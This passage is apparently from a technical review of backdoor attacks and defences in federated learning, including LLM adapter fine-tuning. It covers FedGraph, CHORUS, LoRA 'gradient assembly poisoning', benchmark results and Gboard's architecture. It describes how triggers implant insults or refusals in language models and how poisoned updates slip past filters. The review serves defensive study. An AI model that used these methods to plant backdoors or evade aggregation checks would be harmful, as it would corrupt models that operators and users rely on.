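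The method works only if clean examples dominate in most clients' data, or if the poison comes from several attackers whose triggers and answers differ. Clients must also clean their data honestly. When 40 per cent of clients were malicious and skipped this step, the ASR rose to about 40 per cent. Adding FreqFed on the server brought it back to zero, so the two kinds of defence can work together.

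It is less clear how well the method would work against an attacker who knows about it. The paper tested a backdoor that linked one trigger to four different answers, which made the poisoned examples less alike. ProtegoFed found only 62 per cent of them, but the attack had an ASR of only 0.75 per cent even without a defence, so the test is weak evidence of how well ProtegoFed would stop a successful attack. All the main attacks used a single fixed sentence as the answer. A backdoor that made the model express slanted opinions in many different wordings might produce less uniform gradients.

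### Compromised clients that agree too closely

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) returns to compromised clients. It builds on the observation that clients with a common backdoor send unusually similar adapters, while honest clients' adapters vary with their data. The server draws a graph in which each client is a point and links any two whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then computes three numbers for each client: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest. Finally, it groups the clients by these numbers and keeps the majority group.

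Grouping clients by their position in the graph helps when honest updates are scattered. In one test round, the four compromised clients were all linked to one another and the six honest ones had no links. A filter that selects the densest group of updates could have kept the attackers' updates. FedGraph gave the six honest clients identical descriptions because they had no links, so they formed the majority group.

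With four of ten clients compromised, FedGraph caught 95.5 per cent of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of honest ones. FLAME caught 16 per cent and FreqFed 23 per cent, and each flagged about half of the honest updates. These averages come from one model, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, and one task, in which the trigger made the model insult the user. FreqFed did poorly here on mildly skewed data, which is another reason to be cautious about its success against a poisoned minority in the IID tests.

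Chen and colleagues also state that FedGraph consistently reduces the ASR below 10 per cent, but their results include several exceptions. Two attacks on LLaMA still had ASRs of 18 and 21 per cent, and in a sentiment task the ASR was 29 to 50 per cent across the three models. Ordinary error probably accounts for most of the sentiment result, because the models gave the attacker's label about as often without the trigger.

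Detection was much weaker when fewer clients were compromised. With a single attacker, FedGraph caught only 30 to 40 per cent of the malicious updates, since no other client was sending similar ones. A single attacker also had little effect, with an average ASR of about 10 per cent under plain averaging. With three attackers, however, one of the five attacks got 83 per cent of its updates past the filter and reached an ASR of 34 per cent.

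A further problem is that the trained models seem badly damaged, so the paper's comparison gives little idea of how much the defence would reduce model quality in normal use. Perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, was about 353 with FedGraph and over 255,000 with plain averaging. A perplexity of 100 is equivalent to a choice among 100 equally likely words.

FedGraph also keeps the majority group by design. If most clients had unknowingly collected the same poisoned examples, the filter would have no basis for rejecting their updates.

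### Two normal matrices with a harmful product

With adapters, unlike ordinary updates, a client sends two matrices, B and A, and the model uses their product. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that many systems check and average the two matrices separately. An attacker can then send matrices that each look normal but have a harmful product.

For example, at rank 2, the change to one weight is the product of a row of B and a column of A. If the row is (1, 1) and the column is (1, −1), the change is 1 − 1 = 0. If the column is (1, 1), the change is 1 + 1 = 2. The two columns have the same length, so a check on the length of A would give the same result for both.

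In gradient assembly poisoning, a compromised client first trains a malicious model to use as a target. In each round, it then searches for matrices A and B that move the global model towards the target while each stays within the range of honest clients' matrices. These small shifts accumulate over the rounds. With two of ten clients compromised, a check on matrix lengths detected none of the malicious updates, and FoolsGold detected 1.2 per cent.

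The measured damage was modest and did not depend on a trigger. The share of openly malicious answers rose from 1.4 to 6.6 per cent on LLaMA-7B and from 3.1 to 5.1 per cent on LLaMA-33B. The introduction reports that BLEU, a standard text-quality score, fell from 0.83 to 0.71 on LLaMA-13B, but the results table shows it rising from 0.77 to 0.83. The paper identifies a gap in the checks but does not show that an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor.

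Dong and colleagues suggest checking the product as well, and warn that this would give up some of LoRA's savings. For a check on length, the extra cost can be small, because

‖B · A‖² = trace[(Bᵀ · B) · (A · Aᵀ)]

and both matrices in brackets have only r rows and r columns. The server never has to write out the full product.

Checking each client's product would not be enough if the server averages the matrices separately. Multiplying the average B by the average A combines every client's B with every client's A. With ten clients, that makes 100 products, and only ten of them pair matrices from the same client. The server would also have to check the combined result, or average the clients' products instead of their matrices.

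### Judging an adapter by its answers

Another approach is to run the adapter and look at what the model does. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) develops such a defence for training without a central server. Each participant, or node, exchanges adapters with a few neighbours and averages what it receives, so a backdoor can spread from node to node through honest participants that have never seen a poisoned example.

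The tests used 16 nodes with three neighbours each and strongly non-IID data. One node trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". Its neighbours behaved almost normally for roughly the first ten rounds, but by the end of the 24 rounds their average attack success rate was 48 to 63 per cent, depending on the model and dataset.

The defence, CHORUS, applies two tests to each adapter. In the first, the receiving node shows the model an example in which a request containing an unusual word is refused, then makes another request containing the same word. Backdoored models are much more likely than clean ones to copy the refusal, even when the word is not the attacker's trigger. The nodes that received the adapter compare results and decide by majority vote whether to reject it.

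The second test looks for a refusal that the model has memorised. The node collects phrases that the model tends to produce and measures how much an example raises the probability of each one:

movability = log-probability of the phrase with the example − log-probability without it

The log-probabilities are averages per token (a word or part of a word). An example makes an unfamiliar phrase much more likely, but hardly affects one that the model already produces readily. The node therefore divides the movability of the sender's model by that of its own, and rejects the adapter if the result is below 0.1. In one comparison using the attacker's refusal, movability was −0.08 for the attacker's model and 1.07 for the receiver's, a ratio of −0.07. Biswas and colleagues set the threshold between the values for malicious and honest adapters in their own runs, so it might need adjusting elsewhere.

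With both tests, CHORUS rejected every malicious adapter and at most 4.7 per cent of honest ones. It cut the neighbours' average ASR to 2.2 per cent or less on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and the newer Qwen3-8B. Each test alone missed 8 to 10 per cent of the malicious adapters. In a single run, an attacker that trained specifically to pass the first test succeeded in a later round, but the second test still caught it.

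The defence made training take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long, and Biswas and colleagues tested it only on backdoors that cause refusals. It also relies on the receiver's own model as a clean reference. If the receiver had honestly collected the same poisoned examples, its own model would also have learned the attacker's phrase. CHORUS discards phrases on which the receiver's own movability is low, because it treats them as common expressions, so its second test could discard the attacker's phrase.

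## How the attacks compare under common and realistic conditions

The published attacks differ in what they demand of the attacker as much as in how they work.

| Case | What the attacker hides | How it enters | Which check it passes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement (2018) | Certain cars labelled as birds, chosen sentence endings | One greatly enlarged update | Accuracy tests, sometimes Krum | One client for one round, and a server that accepts long updates |
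| Boosting within a bound (2019) | Some writers' 7s read as 1s | Updates just within the length limit | Loose norm clipping | A client in every round, and knowledge of the limit |
| Edge cases (2020) | Southwest planes labelled as trucks | Mislabelled rare examples | Norm clipping; Krum in the tuned versions | About 0.5 to 1 per cent of clients, and examples that honest clients lack |
| Split trigger (2020) | A four-bar pattern that means "bird" | One bar from each client | RFA and FoolsGold in the original tests | Several clients that take part close together |
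| Neurotoxin and layer attacks (2022–2026) | Insults after certain phrases, and image triggers | Changes to little-used weights or to a few layers | Norm clipping (Neurotoxin), Multi-Krum and FLAME (layer attacks) | Frequent participation and control of the training code |
| A3FL and IBA (2023) | A patch or faint pattern fitted to the model | Poisoned training with a trigger that partly works already | On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeds despite all six BackFed filters | The current global model, extra computing time and digital access to the test image |
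| MIGO, against filters (2025) | Dogs or Southwest planes labelled as trucks | Many small updates of ordinary length | Multi-Krum, FLAME and DeepSight | Three of the ten clients in every round of the main tests |
| Poisoned instruction data (2026) | A fixed answer to questions with a trigger word | Public examples that honest clients collect | Krum and FreqFed, once most clients hold poison | No clients, but a dataset that many of them use |

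Two benchmarks have tested several of these attacks under common conditions. BackFed uses random client selection, with 10 per cent of clients compromised. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lowers the compromised share to as little as 1 per cent and gives clients unequal devices.

### Aggregation rules against repeated attacks

Dao and colleagues ran each attack against plain averaging and seven other rules. Compromised clients poisoned their updates whenever the server selected them. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent over the last 30 rounds of the attack. It leaves out the split trigger, which did worse than the fixed patch under nearly every rule.

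| Server's rule | CIFAR-10: fixed patch | Edge case | A3FL | IBA | Handwritten characters: fixed patch | Edge case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 91.6 | 60.1 | 97.6 |
| Median | 59.5 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 26.4 | 88.5 | 53.7 | 99.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.6 | 93.0 | 86.2 | 99.9 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 54.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
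| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 14.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 99.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 93.8 | 64.7 | 98.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 96.5 | 3.4 | 100.0 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 73.9 |

The trimmed mean almost completely stopped the single-shot attack, but here the ASR was higher with it than with plain averaging in seven of the eight columns and equal in the other. The median did no better on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues explain that compromised clients poison only part of each batch, so their updates differ subtly from honest ones and contain few extreme values to discard. This explains why these rules don't help, but not why they do worse than averaging.

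The server's learning rate may explain the rest, since a high rate makes the model both learn and forget a backdoor faster. Dao and colleagues set the rate to 0.1 in every defence that has one, and rules without one may have applied each combined update in full. This would fit the fixed-patch results on CIFAR-10, where the ASR peaked at 90.9 per cent under the median and the backdoor lasted 6 rounds, while under averaging it peaked at 70.5 per cent and lasted 263. If the rates did differ, the table reflects differences in learning rate as well as in aggregation rule. A rate of 0.1 also makes backdoors last longer and is well below the range they recommend.

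Krum was the most effective rule against the fixed patch and A3FL on CIFAR-10, but it failed completely against IBA on both datasets and against edge cases on handwritten characters. The robust learning rate was the only rule to bring IBA's success rate below 97 per cent, but IBA still succeeded most of the time.

The ASR under the robust learning rate also varied widely between rounds, despite its low averages. On CIFAR-10, every attack reached an ASR of 100 per cent in at least one round. The edge-case backdoor's ASR averaged 2.8 per cent at the end of the attack, but its lifespan was 133 rounds, so the ASR must have risen sharply after the attackers left.

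On handwritten characters, the rule looks much better, but it damages the main task. With no attackers, a model trained from scratch with the rule reached an accuracy of 27.9 per cent, compared with 74.8 per cent for averaging, 73.3 for norm clipping, 70.8 for the trimmed mean, 68.2 for Krum, 54.1 for the median and 10.2 for FoolsGold. The attacked models started from weights pretrained with averaging, so they may have been more accurate than this one, but an operator could not train a useful model from scratch with this rule.

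How well a filter works also depends on the dataset. DeepSight caught 10 per cent of the malicious fixed-patch updates on CIFAR-10 and 94 per cent on handwritten characters, while Multi-Krum's detection rate fell from 83 to 26 per cent.

Dao and colleagues also tried model replacement on two text tasks, predicting the next word in Reddit posts and the sentiment of tweets. The ASR stayed above 95 per cent during the attack and for the 200 rounds after it. Accuracy on the tweets fell by more than three percentage points when the attack began, then gradually recovered. They report no results with defences for these tasks, so the result shows only that plain averaging is as vulnerable on text as on images.

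### Errors and mismatched set-ups

BackFed grew out of an audit of earlier papers, which found differences in how malicious clients participated. These differences alone are large enough to change results. In the original tests of model replacement, the attack took place in a single round. *Attack of the Tails* and IBA used a fixed schedule, and Neurotoxin used consecutive rounds. Over 300 rounds, a malicious client sends one poisoned update if it acts once and 30 if it acts every tenth round, while four clients that act in every round send 1,200.

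Even the baseline differed between papers. The edge-case and IBA papers weighted clients by dataset size, while the model-replacement and split-trigger papers weighted all clients equally.

Most of the coding errors that Dao and colleagues found favoured the attacker. For example, 3DFed is an attack that uses decoy models and noise to mislead defences. Its code miscalculated the distances between clusters in its version of DeepSight, which severely weakened the filter the attack was supposed to evade.

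The alleged error in A3FL's pixel limits is less clear. Many image pipelines subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. For CIFAR-10, this produces values from roughly −2 to 2, which is the range the code allowed. Whether the limit was wrong therefore depends on where in the pipeline the code applied it.

BackFed's developers acknowledge that it may contain mistakes and that it does not cover medical or time-series data. *Defending federated learning against adversarial attacks* (2026), a review of research from 2023 to 2025, lists the lack of standard benchmarks among the field's main obstacles, along with weak performance on non-IID data and poor scalability.

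### Unequal devices and random selection

Chen and colleagues built a test framework called TFLlib and ran six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data. In each round, the server selected ten of the 100 clients at random. Between 1 and 10 per cent of clients were compromised. The server used plain FedAvg with no defence, and the attackers were not supposed to enlarge their updates.

In the practical setting, clients held unevenly divided data (α = 0.9), and some trained less or lost their connection before sending an update. Chen and colleagues drew these handicaps from a bell curve centred on zero, so they were mild. In the ideal setting, data were IID and all devices performed equally well. In both settings, the handwritten characters stayed divided by writer.

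Most papers report the ASR in the final round, which can be misleading when it rises and falls. TFLlib instead uses the last tenth of training. If training lasts T rounds and the ASR in round t is aₜ, the two measures are

mean = average of aₜ over the last T/10 rounds

spread = √(average of (aₜ − mean)² over the same rounds)

Suppose one attack has an ASR of 50 per cent in every late round, while another alternates between 0 and 100. Both have a mean of 50, but the spread is zero for the first and 50 for the second. The second attack's final-round score would be either 0 or 100, depending on when training stopped. Chen and colleagues call the spread a variance, although their formula gives a standard deviation. Their formula for the mean also sums one round too many. With 500 rounds, it adds 51 values and divides by 50, so a constant ASR of 100 per cent would come out as 102.

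A steadier attack is not always more dangerous. If the operator releases the model from a single late round, chosen without regard to the backdoor, the mean gives the attacker's expected success and the spread shows how much the actual success could vary. An attacker who needs the backdoor to work only occasionally could accept a large spread. The mean and spread don't show what happens after the attackers leave, so they don't replace lifespan.

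Chen and colleagues plot their results without listing the values, so only the broad pattern is clear. In the ideal setting, several attacks came close to complete success on many datasets. In the practical setting, several still had a high mean ASR on CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, though the spread on CIFAR-10 was often large.

Results on the two tabular datasets were much less consistent. On Texas100, which contains hospital discharge records, only the edge-case attack worked well at every share of compromised clients. ASR stayed much lower for the distributed attack (DBA), Neurotoxin and model replacement. On Purchase100, which contains shopping records, DBA reached a high ASR at one share of compromised clients, but accuracy on the main task collapsed at that share, so an operator would probably notice the problem before releasing the model. Compromising more clients did not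 reliably strengthen the attack.

Model replacement may have done poorly on tabular data because the attacker's updates were not enlarged. Chen and colleagues argue that a practical attacker should never enlarge updates, because this reduces accuracy on the main task. Without enlargement, model replacement is close to the ordinary data poisoning that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used as their unsuccessful baseline. Chen and colleagues do not report the scaling factors, triggers, target labels or share of poisoned examples, so it is hard to tell how closely each attack follows the original.

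The comparison also cannot show how much random selection weakens an attack. Chen and colleagues cite random selection as one reason for the gap between the two settings, but their numerical definitions of the settings differ only in how uneven the data, devices and connections are.

### How often an attacker is selected

They also argue from probability. With 10 per cent of clients selected per round, an attack that lasts five rounds has a chance of 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, which they describe as almost impossible.

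That is the chance that one particular client is selected in five particular rounds in a row. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients can use any of them. The chance that a round includes at least one is

1 − (90/100 · 89/99 · … · 81/91) ≈ 0.67

so about two thirds of rounds include an attacker, and five given rounds in a row do so about 13 per cent of the time. Most attacks don't need consecutive rounds anyway. Even a lone compromised client would take part in about 50 of the 500 rounds in the text and tabular tests, and about 200 of the 2,000 rounds in the image tests.

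A second calculation is more persuasive. Chen and colleagues find that an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99 per cent chance of at least four compromised clients among the ten in a round. The exact number is 69, because the server does not select the same client twice in a round, but the difference does not affect the conclusion. The repeated version of DBA had four attackers in every round, which no realistic attacker could arrange under random selection. The argument applies to attacks that need several clients at once, but has little force against edge-case poisoning, which one client at a time can carry out.

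### What the platforms offer

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. Eleven list no defence against poisoning. The other three (IBM's platform, Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower) all offer Krum. Eight of the 14 are meant for real deployments rather than only simulations, and six of those list no defence.

The survey covers software packages, not the services that companies build with them, and an operator can add a defence that the package lacks. The survey may also understate the protection available, because nine of the 11 platforms without a listed defence offer differential privacy. The central form of differential privacy includes the clipping and noise that Sun and colleagues used against backdoors, but the survey does not specify which form each platform offers.

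Chen and colleagues object that attack papers assume secure aggregation, which hides enlarged updates, even though more than half of the industrial platforms do not provide it. But at least one very large service, Google's Android keyboard Gboard, has used it. According to *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Google trained language models for Gboard with secure aggregation over thousands of clients per round. Filters like FLAME could not run on such a system.

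### Production systems and the cost of phones

The argument that research exaggerates the threat is older than TFLlib. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many clients an attacker could realistically compromise. It put the limit at about 0.1 per cent for an attacker who only poisons data, and 0.01 per cent for one who breaks into the device and alters updates. Earlier papers on attacks that lower accuracy had assumed up to 25 per cent, which would be 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations.

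Even 0.01 per cent of a billion phones is 100,000 phones, which would cost 2.5 million dollars at the 25 dollars each that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and keep adapting to changes in the app. The researchers point out that someone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud, and that an insider able to compromise a tenth or more of the clients could probably control the server as well.

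Shejwalkar and colleagues ran experiments with between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, using attacks intended to lower accuracy on all inputs. Under plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1 per cent of clients lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent. Altered updates from 0.01 per cent of clients lowered it to 73.4 per cent. The researchers call plain averaging highly robust, but a loss of ten points would matter to most operators. With a robust aggregation rule, the loss was usually below one point, even when 1 per cent of clients were compromised, and norm clipping protected the model as well as more complicated rules did.

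They also measured how much the rules reduced accuracy when there was no attack. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, Krum cut accuracy from 86.6 to 46.9 per cent, a far larger loss than BackFed found on handwritten characters. Norm clipping did not measurably reduce accuracy.

These results do not carry over directly to backdoors. Honest clients counteract an attack on general accuracy because they all train on inputs that the attack tries to make the model get wrong. They counteract a backdoor for a rare input much less, and such a backdoor is meant to leave accuracy unchanged. Edge-case backdoors got past norm clipping with 0.5 to 1 per cent of clients compromised. That is still five to ten times the realistic limit of 0.1 per cent for data poisoning, and none of the studies above tested edge-case backdoors at that limit in a network of millions of clients.

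Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective among small groups of institutions, such as companies and hospitals, even under plain averaging. That conclusion does not extend to all backdoors, because later instruction-tuning experiments found them effective when many institutions held the same poisoned examples.

### Google's keyboard before and after 2026

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained Gboard's models until recently and how its new system works. Under the old system, about 6,500 phones took part in each round. If phones were selected uniformly at random and 0.01 per cent were compromised, about half of all rounds would include at least one compromised phone. At 0.1 per cent, nearly every round would. But each compromised phone would supply only one of about 6,500 updates, whereas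 in most experiments it supplies one in ten.

The old system also limited how often a phone could contribute. For one English model, the limit was once every six days. Over 5,000 rounds, each phone could contribute at most eight times, at least 561 rounds apart. An attacker would therefore have needed a different phone for each of the 40 to 100 consecutive attack rounds in the Neurotoxin tests.

However, phones could be selected only while charging, connected to Wi-Fi and free of other constraints. Phones that were available more often, or at times when few others were, had a higher chance of selection. An attacker could exploit this by leaving phones plugged in all day. For a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days of training, but only 8.5 million contributed.

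Google also used differential privacy. The 2024 survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* describes Gboard's training as clipping the updates and adding noise to the global model. Clipping limits what any one phone can contribute, but under secure aggregation the phone has to clip its update before encrypting it, so a hacked phone could in principle skip this step.

In the new system, phones encrypt and upload their training examples instead of computing updates. A program then trains the model inside secure hardware in Google's data centres. The hardware hides the data from the operator and proves which program is running. Before uploading, a phone can check that only published programs can read its data.

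This design limits which attacks are possible, although Daly and colleagues introduced it for privacy and efficiency and describe no defence against poisoning. A compromised phone can no longer enlarge an update, choose which weights or layers to change, or shape its update to pass a filter. That rules out model replacement, Neurotoxin, the layer attacks and MIGO in their published forms. Clipping also moves to the data centre, where a phone cannot skip it.

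Mislabelled or misleading examples can still enter the training data, and the new system includes more phones. For the Japanese model, it collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them, so a poisoned upload that arrived in time was certain to be used. Training ran for 3,000 rounds of 6,500 uploads, so each upload was used only once or twice. Because training starts after the uploads arrive, an attacker cannot keep refitting a trigger to the current model as A3FL and IBA do, though a trigger fitted to an earlier released model might still work.

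The operator also cannot read the examples to look for poison, so any search for suspicious data would have to be part of the published program. Differential privacy provides some protection because it limits how much one phone's data can affect the result, and the best new English model used a third of the old model's privacy budget. But the guarantee weakens quickly for a group of phones. Under the measure Google uses, the bound for ten cooperating phones is a hundred times as large as for one.

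### Attacks on public record

A brief search of news reports and research in December 2026 found no named case of a backdoor attack on a deployed federated system. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) draws on documented incidents, academic research and industry reports from healthcare, finance, connected devices and vehicles, but its abstract names no specific incident.

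The lack of known cases is consistent with how hard it is to compromise enough phones, but it is weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. A working backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, and a server that uses secure aggregation keeps no individual updates for an investigator to examine. INSS, an Israeli institute for security studies, warns in its *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026) that when training data stay on users' devices, defenders may not detect an attack until long after the model is in use.
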